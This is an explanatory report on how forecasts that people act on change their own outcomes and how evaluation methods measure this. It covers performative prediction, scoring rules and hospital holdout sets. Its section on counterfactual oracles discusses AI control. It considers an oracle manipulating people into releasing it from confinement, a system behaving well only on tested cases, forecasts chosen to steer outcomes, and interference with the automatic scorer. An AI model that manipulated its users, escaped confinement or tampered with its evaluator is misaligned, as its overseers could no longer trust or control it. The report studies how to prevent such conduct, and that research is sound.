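# Does accuracy on outcomes a predictor cannot influence carry over to predictions people act on?

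## Three reasons a test score can differ from accuracy in use

A prediction that people read can change the outcome it is about. Suppose a traffic service warns of a jam on a main road, and enough drivers choose another route that the road stays clear. Anyone who compares the forecast with the traffic will count it as an error, yet the service may have been right that the road would have jammed without the warning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of research on such effects, say that traffic forecasts can be self-negating. Other predictions are self-fulfilling. If a video platform displays a video prominently because it predicts that a visitor will like it, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it.

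In both situations the score mixes the predictor's judgement with the effect of announcing the prediction. An evaluator who wants to measure the judgement alone has a reason to score only uninfluenced cases, where the prediction could not affect the outcome because the event had already happened, nobody saw the prediction, or nobody acted on it. In a case in use, somebody reads the prediction and may act on it. Accuracy in use is how well predictions that people have read and acted on match the outcomes that follow, and a hospital or court usually wants to know this before relying on a predictor. The test instead measures accuracy on uninfluenced cases. How far that accuracy carries over to use depends on what else changes between test and use, and working this out first requires a way of scoring a probability.

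### Scoring a probability

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a measure that forecasters still use. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he wanted to stop forecasters from "hedging", that is, from announcing whatever would score well in place of what they thought would happen. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those in the form given here.)

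If the true probability of the event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error. The term q(1 − q) depends only on how uncertain the event is. It is largest, at 0.25, when q is 0.5, and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster who can choose only p does best by setting p equal to q.

The Brier loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the predictor reports its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the general definition in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting p when the belief is q, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if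 any report other than q scores strictly worse. Absolute error is not proper because it rewards pushing every forecast to 0 or 1, as Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. If the true probability is 0.8, a forecast of 1 has an expected absolute error of 0.2, while a forecast of 0.8 has an expected absolute error of 0.32.

A loss is hard to interpret alone, so evaluators often convert it into a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's loss divided by the loss of a reference forecast. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one no better than the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. The reference is usually the long-run frequency of the event or the assumption that the latest conditions will persist, according to the verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists. Ten real rain forecasts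 in Brier's paper had a loss of 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 0.3 every time would have given a loss of 0.42, so the real forecasts have a skill score of about 0.55.

### Performative prediction

Brier could assume that forecasts do not influence outcomes, because a rain forecast does not affect the weather, but economists could not assume this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with authority and reach would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect, from a public one, and asked whether a public prediction could still come true. Suppose R(p) is the outcome that follows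 when the public reads the prediction p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal at some point, where p = R(p). A prediction at that point is called a fixed point, and it is correct given that the public has read it.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and gave it its present name. A prediction is performative if it changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts. In the paper's opening example, a bank estimates a high risk of default, so it charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk. In the formal setting, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data D(θ), and the goal is to minimise the model's expected loss on D(θ). Ordinary training instead minimises the loss on one fixed distribution, usually that of past data.

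Performative stability and performative optimality then become different targets. A model is performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. To put numbers on their example, suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 when the forecast is 0.5, and rises by 0.02 for each further 0.1 of forecast. A forecaster trained without any such influence predicts 0.7, but the chance in use is then 0.74. The stable forecast is 0.75, which exactly matches the resulting chance of heads and has an expected Brier loss of 0.188. A forecast of 0.83 has a lower loss, 0.183, even though the chance of heads is then only 0.77,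 because it moves that chance further from 0.5 and so makes the toss easier to predict.

A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that honest forecasts score best once a forecast can influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the outcome's probability after the forecast is made. The direction of the error depends on how outcomes respond. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models one case in which the true probability drifts towards the forecast and another in which a confident forecast pushes it back towards 0.5. For likely events, the best-scoring forecast is too high in the first case and too low in the second. A predictor that tried to maximise its score could exploit either effect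 and manipulate the world through its forecasts.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys a field that has grown quickly since 2020 and sorts its problems by how much the deployer knows about how the model affects the data. Stability is comparatively easy to check by retraining on present data and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is hard to check because it requires comparing the model's results with those every other model would have produced. In the survey's traffic example, a navigation system sends everyone leaving a concert down the same small road, turning the fastest route into a slow one.

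### Four ways to obtain uninfluenced cases

An evaluator can remove the predictor's influence by asking about things it cannot affect, such as the weather or the past. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes backtesting, the usual shortcut for language models, in which the evaluator restricts the system to what people knew at some earlier date and asks about events between then and now. Backtesting avoids the wait for real future outcomes, which can take months or years, and the predictions cannot affect events that have already happened. However, the evaluator can only use questions that already have an answer.

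Hiding predictions at random is slower, but it lets the evaluator test on the population that matters. Each hidden prediction creates a withheld case, in which people don't see the prediction until the outcome is known, so it doesn't influence that outcome. The counterfactual oracle, a proposed question-answering AI, does this through a random "erasure" that keeps an answer from people and sends it to automatic scoring. The medical equivalent is a holdout set of patients for whom the hospital issues no risk score. Because chance decides which predictions stay hidden, the hidden and published cases are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded.

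Evaluators often have records but no experiment, so they test the predictor on cases where nobody acted. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that a lender who follows a model can end up with data only on approved loans. The rejected applicants, presumably those who looked riskiest, never had the chance to repay or default. The cases in the test therefore differ from the rest in whatever the lender based its decisions on.

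The remaining option is to keep the prediction visible and randomise the action. This suits conditional predictions, such as the chance of a delay if the city closes a bridge. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2011 result by Chen and colleagues that a decision maker can elicit accurate conditional predictions by choosing at random and giving every action some chance. When chance decides, the prediction does not affect whether the bridge closes. The drawback is that the city will sometimes close a bridge it wanted open. Randomising also removes only the prediction's influence through the decision, so the prediction can still affect delays if commuters read it and change their plans.

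### Splitting the difference into three gaps

The difference between a predictor's loss on a test whose outcomes it cannot influence and its loss in use has three parts.

- The case-mix gap arises because the cases in the test are of a different kind from the cases in use.
- The behaviour gap arises because the predictor answers differently in use than in the test.
- The influence gap arises because the prediction, once people have read it, changes the outcome.

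The split is this report's own way of organizing the reasons, not a theorem. The closest published result is an identity from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who write a model's loss in use as its loss under current conditions plus the change in loss caused by deploying it. They call reducing the first term learning and reducing the second steering. Both terms use the same model, so the identity does not cover a predictor that answers differently once it is in use.

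In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests a traffic forecasting system on quiet roads and shows the forecasts to nobody. The true risk of a jam there is 0.1, the system forecasts 0.1, and the expected Brier loss is 0.09. The city, however, wants forecasts for its busy roads. While the forecasts are still unread, the risk there is 0.8, the system forecasts 0.8, and the expected loss is 0.16. When the forecasts go out to the public, the system forecasts 0.6 instead, perhaps because its operators tuned the public version to avoid alarm. If the risk stayed at 0.8, the expected loss would be 0.20. But some drivers read the forecast and divert, which lowers the risk to 0.4 and raises the expected loss to 0.28.

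| Situation | Jam risk (q) | Forecast (p) | Error (p − q)² | Difficulty q(1 − q) | Brier loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet roads, forecast unread | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | |
| Busy roads, forecast unread | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 (case mix) |
| Busy roads, public answer, no driver has seen it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 (behaviour) |
| Busy roads, public answer, drivers respond | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.08 (influence) |

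The gaps add up to 0.19, the full difference between 0.09 and 0.28, because each gap is measured from the loss in the row above. A gap can also be negative. If the evaluator had tested on busy roads for a city that wanted forecasts for quiet ones, the case-mix gap would have been −0.07.

The size of each gap depends on the order of the steps. Every row of the table describes a situation that could occur. In the third, the forecaster gives its public answer but the message fails to go out. If the risk instead fell to 0.4 while the forecast was still 0.8, the influence gap would be 0.24 and the behaviour gap −0.12, but that situation would never occur because the drivers were responding to a forecast of 0.6.

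Case mix covers unrecorded traits as well as recorded ones. Two roads may have the same width and traffic count, but one may run past a school that appears in no database. Matching the test roads to the busy roads on the recorded figures would leave that difference in place. Case mix also covers changes in who turns up. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital triage model that alters the pattern of arrivals while the relation between symptoms and conditions stays the same. The model caused this change, but it belongs under case mix because the influence gap covers only changes to the outcome of a given case, and no given patient's outcome is different.

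Withholding forecasts at random on the busy roads would remove the case-mix gap. It would also remove the behaviour gap if the forecaster gave the same forecasts whether or not the public was going to see them, and the test loss would then be 0.20. The last 0.08 of the gap would remain, because drivers cannot respond to forecasts that are withheld.

### Difficulty and skill in a raw loss

The forecaster's error accounts for 0.04 of the 0.19, and difficulty accounts for the other 0.15. The case-mix gap comes entirely from difficulty, because the forecaster stated the exact risk on both kinds of road. The influence gap happens to come entirely from difficulty too. The forecast was 0.2 too low before the drivers read it and 0.2 too high afterwards, so the error stayed the same size while the risk moved closer to a half.

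Any average over many forecasts contains the same mixture. Kolassa gives the standard decomposition of the Brier loss, which is reliability (how far stated probabilities lie from observed frequencies) minus resolution (how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones) plus uncertainty. In his example of 64 forecasts, reliability is 0.012, resolution is 0.061 and uncertainty is 0.249, and the loss is 0.199. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. If an event happens once in a hundred times, anyone who always says 0.01 will have a loss of about 0.01.

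A language model's score can depend far more on the questions than on which model is tested. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) scored seven models on 40 resolved questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction site. Differences between questions explained 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between models explained 0.5%. Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge that seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, but the first barely changed when they left out one model at a time. An average Brier score on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to the score to expect on another.

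Evaluators correct for question difficulty in several ways. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses market prices as the reference forecast, because the same event may be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled hours before the end. Until March 2026, the public benchmark ForecastBench ranked systems by an adjusted score, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), that subtracts an estimate of a question's difficulty from the Brier loss on that question and then adds back the average difficulty. The benchmark now uses an index derived from that score.

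These corrections adjust for difficulty that existed before anyone read the forecast. They can mislead when the forecast influences outcomes, because the reference may be based on outcomes that occurred without it. On the busy roads, the historical frequency of jams is 0.8, but it falls to 0.4 once drivers respond to the public warnings. A reference forecast of 0.8 then has a loss of 0.40, so the forecaster's loss of 0.28 gives a skill score of 0.30. Against a reference forecast of 0.4, which has a loss of 0.24, the same forecasts have a skill score of −0.17.

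### Accurate in use and useful

A higher loss in use does not mean that the forecasts did harm. In the example, they halved the frequency of jams even though their loss rose by 0.08. Suppose the risk falls linearly as the forecast rises, from 0.8 at a forecast of 0 to 0.4 at a forecast of 0.6. The fixed point is then 0.48. A service that wanted accurate forecasts would announce 0.48, see jams 48% of the time, and have an expected loss just under 0.25. If it wanted fewer jams, it would do better to keep announcing 0.6, which would hold them to 40%, even though that forecast is 0.2 too high every day.

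Meteorologists distinguish a forecast's quality from its value, even though the forecast cannot affect the weather. In the verification guide, a forecast has good quality if it matches what happened and good value if it helps somebody make a better decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly but may still help the forecaster on duty.

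When a prediction influences the outcome, accuracy can conflict with achieving a good result. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), by Kim and Perdomo, says accuracy may be "a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions. Their example, as Kehrenberg and colleagues retell it, is a school district that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate so that it can help them, and therefore hopes its predictions will turn out false. Fybish and Susnjak describe the reverse case: doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a patient is predicted to die, and the patient dies.

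Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, equally accurate forecasts lead to very different outcomes. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. With the paper's response function, a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would make the probability of a run equal to the forecast. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, but a run is nine times as likely with the second.

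## An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

A reward for accuracy would give the newspaper's AI in the bank-run example no reason to prefer the forecast that spares the bank. AI safety researchers worry about the same problem in far more capable systems. They call an AI that can only answer questions an "oracle", and hope this restriction will keep a powerful system from doing harm. But people read the answers and act on them, so an oracle can still affect the world, and some answers may score well because they change the outcome to fit. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads, a design it calls the counterfactual oracle.

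Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would trick or persuade people into releasing it from confinement, which brings the highest possible reward. With an ordinary reward, the oracle would give that answer. Shutting it down before anyone reads the answer would remove this incentive, but also any incentive to give useful answers. They therefore score only a small random share of the answers and hide those from people.

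### How erasure works

A user asks the oracle for a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random event E, called the erasure, has a small probability of happening, and whether it happens determines where the answer goes.

- If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
- If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic scorer stores it, waits for the value of F to arrive from a source chosen in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came.

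Let I_E be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and let R be the reward for accuracy. The oracle's actual reward is

R′ = I_E R,

and its expected value is P(E) × E(R | E). The oracle cannot change P(E), so it does best with the answer that has the highest expected score in erased episodes. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle earns nothing, because people read only those answers whose reward is already zero.

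Suppose R is the negative of the squared error, −(F − o)². Its expected value in erased episodes is

E(R | E) = −(o − E(F | E))² − Var(F | E).

Nobody reads the answer in the scored episodes, so the mean and variance of the outcome F don't depend on what the oracle answers. The best answer is therefore o = E(F | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer.

This argument fails if the oracle's answer can affect the chance of erasure. With a squared-error reward, a scored answer earns zero at best and a read answer always earns zero, so the oracle would gain by making erasure less likely if it could. The argument also fails if the oracle can manipulate the scorer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it cannot.

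Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, shows that the design does not need a reward function. A system that predicts the next item in a series of observations can do the same job if it always predicts as though it had just received a message announcing an erasure. This requires that, after an erasure, each possible observation has the same probability whatever the prediction was. The prediction then simply means what would have happened if nobody had seen it. A prediction that has to come true after people read it is harder to interpret, because its value depends on where the fixed points are, and finding those requires a good understanding of how people respond.

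### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small experiment in which investors and consumers respond to forecasts. The oracle predicts the profit of one of 26 fictional companies, numbered 1 to 26. If nobody reads the forecast, company i makes a profit of b = 26 − i, so these profits run from 25 down to 0. If people read a forecast of p, the profit is instead

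0.7b + 0.6p.

The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input is the company's identity, and it learns only from erased episodes.

During training, the mean squared error on erased episodes fell to zero. The error on read episodes did not, because the network was predicting what profits would be if nobody read the forecasts. A perfect learner forecasts this unread profit, b. When the forecast is read, the formula gives a profit of 1.3b, so the forecast is too low by 0.3b. For company 20, where b is 6, the network forecasts 6 and the profit is 7.8. The average of b² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error on read episodes settles at 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1.

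The influence gap accounts for all of the 19.1. There is no case-mix gap, because the same companies appear in erased and read episodes. There is also no behaviour gap, because none of the network's inputs indicate whether an episode is erased or read.

A forecast that comes true after people read it must satisfy p = 0.7b + 0.6p, which gives p = 1.75b. For company 20 this fixed point is 10.5. A developer who repeatedly retrained the network on read episodes would move its forecast toward 10.5 in steps. A forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, a forecast of 7.8 leads to 8.88, a forecast of 8.88 leads to 9.53, and so on. Users who know the formula can work out from the forecast of 6 that the profit will be 7.8, but this correction holds only if they keep it private. If they publish 7.8 instead of 6, the profit will be 8.88.

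The forecasts still rank the companies correctly after people read them, because every company's profit rises by the same 30%. An investor who only wants to know which company will earn the most can still rely on them. The ranking could be wrong if people reacted strongly to forecasts about some companies and ignored others.

The same formula shows why it would be risky to reward forecasts that people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that −(F − o)² differs from another proper scoring rule, 2Fo − o², only by the term F². The oracle cannot influence F in an erased episode, so the same answer scores best under both rules. If the oracle were also rewarded for forecasts that people read, the best answers under the two rules would be very different. For company 20, the score under the first rule is highest at the fixed point of 10.5, while the score under the second increases without limit as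 the forecast rises, because a higher forecast produces a higher profit.

### Random selection after the answer

The network in this experiment saw only a company's identity. A more capable system might detect clues that a particular answer will count as a test. Paul Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that random selection can make such clues impossible, however capable the system is.

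Christiano starts from ordinary supervised learning, in which developers collect and label examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The world may change after the training data are collected, or the system may rely on patterns in those data that do not hold elsewhere. Developers can respond by collecting data throughout deployment and by making the training data as similar as possible to the cases the system handles in use, ideally a random subset of them. In what Christiano calls counterfactual oversight, the system makes its decision about each case before a random draw determines whether somebody will label that case and add it to the training data.

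If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot behave well only on tested cases, because the result does not exist when it answers. This holds even if the system is highly intelligent and has every incentive to behave differently when untested. Let x be the case, a the system's answer and T the result of the draw. T is independent of the pair (x, a), so this pair has the same distribution in tested and untested cases. Any measure of quality that depends only on the case and the answer therefore has the same expected value in both.

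With a limited number of tests, the averages can still differ by luck, but Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large difference. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and the developers test 1,000 randomly chosen cases, there is less than a 1.4% chance that the test average differs from the average over all cases by more than 0.05. This holds even if the developers don't trust the system or understand how it works. It also holds if the cases change over time, because the tested cases change along with the rest.

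Christiano expects the full procedure to be overkill in most applications, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training data. He values having a solution for extreme cases that is almost perfectly robust and takes relatively few resources. However, the guarantee only concerns averages. If one answer in 10,000 would be disastrous and the developers test 1% of answers, there is a 99% chance that they will not test the disastrous one.

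Selecting cases at random after the oracle answers therefore closes both the behaviour gap and the case-mix gap, but the influence gap remains when the score depends on a later outcome. Every forecast has two potential outcomes, one if nobody reads it and one if people do. The random draw is independent of this pair, but it determines which of the two happens. The test therefore estimates how well the forecasts match the unread outcomes across all cases. More tests make that estimate more precise, but they still don't measure how accurate the forecasts are when people use them.

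Christiano's setting largely lacks this problem because a person evaluates the answer itself. Suppose a company uses an AI to translate letters, and a bilingual employee grades a random 1% of the translations. The grade depends on the letter and the translation, not on whether the company sends the translation to a customer. Good grades on the sample therefore carry over to the other 99%, as Christiano concludes. The influence gap would return if the company held back the sampled translations and graded each one by whether the customer placed an order.

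Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, connects the two proposals by treating an erasure as the random selection of the current episode for training. The oracle learns from labelled examples and keeps learning during use, and its output stays isolated until scoring so that it cannot affect the label. People may read the question to produce the label, but not the oracle's answer. This isolation matters much more for a forecast than for a translation, because a published forecast can change the event that supplies its label.

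Continued learning lets the oracle adjust when conditions change, but Wei Dai warns that it may perform very badly while it adjusts. Random selection makes performance equal in tested and untested cases, but it can be poor in both. Wei Dai also disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that the design is safe, partly because training may produce a system that pursues something other than its score in the current episode. If so, good scores on hidden answers would not rule out manipulation.

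### How wrong a read answer can be

An oracle can score perfectly on erased episodes and still be wrong by any amount on read ones. If we replace the 0.6 in the company experiment's formula with another number k, the oracle still forecasts b and has no error on erased episodes, but its error on read episodes becomes (k − 0.3)b. When k is 0.3, the read forecasts are exactly right, and when k is 3, they are off by 2.7 times the profit the company would have made if nobody had read the forecast.

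An evaluator who chooses the forecaster with the better test score can get the one that is less accurate in use. On the busy roads of the traffic example, a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle would forecast 0.8, the risk when nobody reads the forecast. Its expected Brier loss on withheld forecasts would be 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the system that forecasts 0.6. If the risk keeps falling along the same straight line as the public forecast rises, a public forecast of 0.8 lowers the risk to 0.27. The oracle's expected loss in use is then 0.48, compared with 0.28 for the system that forecasts 0.6.

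A defender of the design can reply that a counterfactual oracle does not search for answers that influence people, so any influence is accidental and may well be small. *Predicting perverse donors*, a post about forecasts that have to come true after people read them, gives some reasons to expect small effects. Several people usually deliberate carefully over a large donation, and donors have more or less fixed budgets, so a forecast of the gift will rarely change it much. When predictions do make themselves true, notably in politics, the outcome was often finely balanced already.

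The same post describes a case in which a forecast has a large influence because it makes somebody consider a new course of action. The owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI for next year's profit, and the AI answers zero. The owner concludes that a major problem is coming and closes the company, which makes the forecast true. A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to answer zero in order to cause the closure. But it would still answer zero if the company were going to earn nothing anyway, and the owner might then look for the problem and solve it, so accidental influence can also be large. In the 26-company experiment, the oracle made no attempt to influence anyone, and profits still came out 30% above its forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose that response as an illustration, so it is not evidence about how people usually behave.

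An evaluator cannot measure the size of the influence from erased episodes alone, because the public never sees the answers in them. But erasure is random, so an evaluator who also records outcomes in read episodes has a controlled experiment on the effect of publishing. For the 26 companies, average profit would be 16.25 in read episodes and 12.5 in erased ones, so publishing would raise it by 3.75 on average. The difference in average loss between read and erased episodes estimates the influence gap. The evaluator has to keep read episodes out of the oracle's training, or training could again reward influential answers.

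Armstrong suggests another check, which does not require waiting for outcomes. The user asks the predictor for one prediction that assumes an erasure and another that does not, and treats a large difference as a sign that the prediction could be manipulative. For company 20, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5. Publishing the forecast of 6 raises the profit by only 1.8, so the difference of 4.5 overstates the effect of publishing it.

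In the example that gives *Predicting perverse donors* its name, the two quantities are much further apart. A donor has already written a cheque for £1 million and could give up to £2 million but, after hearing any forecast, will replace the cheque with one for £1 less than the forecast. The only forecast that can come true is zero. A counterfactual oracle would forecast £1 million, and the donor would give £999,999. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the forecast, the only accurate forecast is £2 million. In both versions, the accurate forecast would be the same whatever the amount on the original cheque. The counterfactual forecast does report that amount, and it is wrong by only £1.

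### Leaks between erased and read answers

E(F | E) is the expected outcome in a world without forecasts only if erasing the answer leaves people uninformed. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn users not to ask a second oracle a question after the first oracle's answer to it has been erased. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the two oracles' answers. The user wants E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer, but the first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), which includes the effect of people reading the second oracle's answer.

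Suppose each oracle's answer has a 1% chance of being erased, and a user whose answer about company 20 is erased asks a second oracle once. Under the company formula, if both answers are erased, nobody has a forecast and the profit is 6. The second oracle is scored only in that case, so it answers 6, and if people read that answer, the profit is 7.8. When the first oracle's answer is erased, the profit is therefore 7.8 with probability 0.99 and 6 with probability 0.01, so its best answer is the average, about 7.78. If users kept asking new oracles until they got an answer, the public would always have a forecast, and every oracle's best answer would be the fixed point of 10.5.

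Several oracles can cause the same leak even if nobody repeats a question. A reader of Wei Dai's post imagines different groups building their own counterfactual oracles to predict the stock market. When one group's forecast is erased, the others are still public, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the other forecasts have influenced. If two oracles forecast the profit of company 20, each with its own 1% chance of erasure, and the public responds to whichever forecast it sees, both forecasts settle at about 10.39.

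| Arrangement for company 20 | Forecast people read | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One oracle, no repeated questions | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Users ask a second oracle once after an erasure | 7.78 | 8.87 | 1.09 |
| Two oracles with separate erasures | 10.39 | 10.43 | 0.04 |
| Users keep asking until they get an answer | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

Leakage makes the forecasts more accurate in use here, because the public's response now affects the outcomes the oracles train on. But the forecasts no longer show what the company would have earned without them. With the perverse donor, the same process would push the forecasts towards zero or £2 million, and they would no longer give any information about the original cheque.

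A shared random draw would stop the leak between rival oracles, since all their forecasts about a company would be erased together, but the groups would have to cooperate. Users can avoid the other leak by accepting that an erased question gets no answer. Going without a profit forecast may be a minor inconvenience, but withholding a prediction can seriously harm a patient whose treatment depends on it.

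The oracle might also exert influence through the scorer. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score and is not causally independent of the oracle. One reply was that a simple scorer, which stores the answer in memory and measures its distance from an independently produced label, should be much harder to interfere with than a person who reads the answer. Wei Dai had written that interference could not happen with a secure scorer of this kind, but later added a note withdrawing that view.

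### Too few scored answers

When erasures are rare, users can read most answers, but the oracle gets little feedback. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 questions give about 10 scored answers, and there is a 37% chance that 100 questions give none. Ten answers are too few for a useful measure of accuracy. If the true risk is 0.8 and the forecast is 0.8, each Brier loss is either 0.04 or 0.64, and the average of 10 such losses has a standard error of about 0.08, which is about twice the difference in expected loss between forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6.

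Learning is slow for the same reason. Armstrong and O'Rourke's chart of the company experiment counts only erased episodes, and at an erasure rate of 1%, producing 500 of them would take about 50,000 questions. The learner must also ignore the zero reward that follows a read answer. Zero is a perfect score under the squared-error rule, so a learner that treated it as feedback would be trained as if 99% of its answers were perfect. The network in the experiment avoids this because it receives no feedback from read episodes.

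Users can raise the erasure rate, but they would lose more answers. They can also ask many questions in one episode, as Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, with a reward equal to the sum of the scores. With 50 questions per episode, 1,000 episodes would give about 500 scored answers. These would be less informative than 500 separate tests, because one unexpected event could affect all 50 outcomes in an episode. Or users can train the oracle on past events first, then use erasures to check and update it. Most of the training data would then come from cases not chosen at random, and Christiano's guarantee would apply only to the later checks.

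### Which questions suit the design

E(F | E) is the right quantity when reading the answer doesn't affect the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather, or when the user wants to know what would happen without the answer. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* announced the winners of a competition for the best questions to ask an oracle. Wei Dai won the $350 prize for questions to a counterfactual oracle, and the best suggestions in that category asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves.

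Suppose a research team would need a year to solve a problem. If an erasure hides the oracle's answer from the team, the team does the work, and the scorer compares the answer with the team's solution. Otherwise the team reads the answer immediately and saves the year. The team wants to know what it would have produced without the oracle, and the oracle has an incentive to predict exactly that. Accuracy in use is undefined here, because a team that has the answer never does the work that would provide the comparison.

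Questions about actions need more care. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. If they gave it only after a favourable answer, no patient would receive it in the erased episodes, and there would be no result to score the answer against.

People may also act without having read the answer. Suppose a finance ministry asks whether a bank will fail, to decide whether to rescue it. The ministry wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, but E(F | E) is the expected outcome when the ministry doesn't have the oracle's answer. If officials would have noticed the trouble and rescued the bank anyway, the oracle should give a low probability of failure. Officials might take this to mean that the bank is sound and decide not to rescue it, and the bank would then fail.

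E(F | E) is the wrong quantity for users who need to prepare for what happens after publication. If a city publishes a forecast of traffic jams and also uses it to decide how many traffic officers to send out, it will send too many, because the forecast doesn't account for drivers who read it and take other routes. *Predicting perverse donors* gives the example of asking for the value of the most undervalued stock on an exchange. A counterfactual oracle would give the stock's value in a market where nobody had the forecast, but investors who read the forecast would buy the stock and drive up its price.

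## Hospital risk scores tested on patients whose score is withheld

Doctors often need to know what will happen if nobody reads the prediction, which is what a counterfactual oracle estimates. QRISK3, a British score, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from facts such as age and blood pressure. A doctor who sees a high score may prescribe statins or drugs that lower blood pressure. If the drugs work, fewer of the high-scoring patients fall ill.

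That success biases the records developers need to build the next version of the score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, explain that patients who take blood-pressure drugs because of QRISK3 have a lower risk than they otherwise would. A new score fitted to their outcomes would underestimate the danger of hypertension, and doctors who relied on it would treat too few people. Keeping the old score forever would not solve the problem, because it gradually becomes less accurate as populations and medical practice change.

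### Risk with and without the score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues distinguish two risks for a patient with characteristics x. The first, f(x), is the probability of the event when doctors have no score, and the second, g(x), is the probability when a score guides care. The value of g depends on the score that doctors see. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting whether predictions change outcomes, makes this dependence explicit by treating the probability of the outcome as a function of both the patient and the prediction.

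Suppose a patient has a 50% risk of a heart attack without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment. Doctors do not treat such patients unless a score prompts them to, so f is 0.5. When they do see a score, the intensity of treatment equals the stated risk r, so a score of 50% leads to treatment at half intensity. The risk in use is then

g = 0.5 − 0.4r.

A score of 50% is accurate for patients whose doctors never see it, since half of them have a heart attack. Among patients whose doctors do see it, only 30% have one, because the score prompted treatment that worked. The score is therefore 20 percentage points too high for these patients.

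The Brier loss would not reveal this error. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so the average loss is 0.25 in both groups. When the score is withheld, the whole loss comes from the difficulty of the prediction. When the score is used, 0.04 comes from error and 0.21 from difficulty. An evaluator would have to compare the stated risk with the observed frequency to notice the change.

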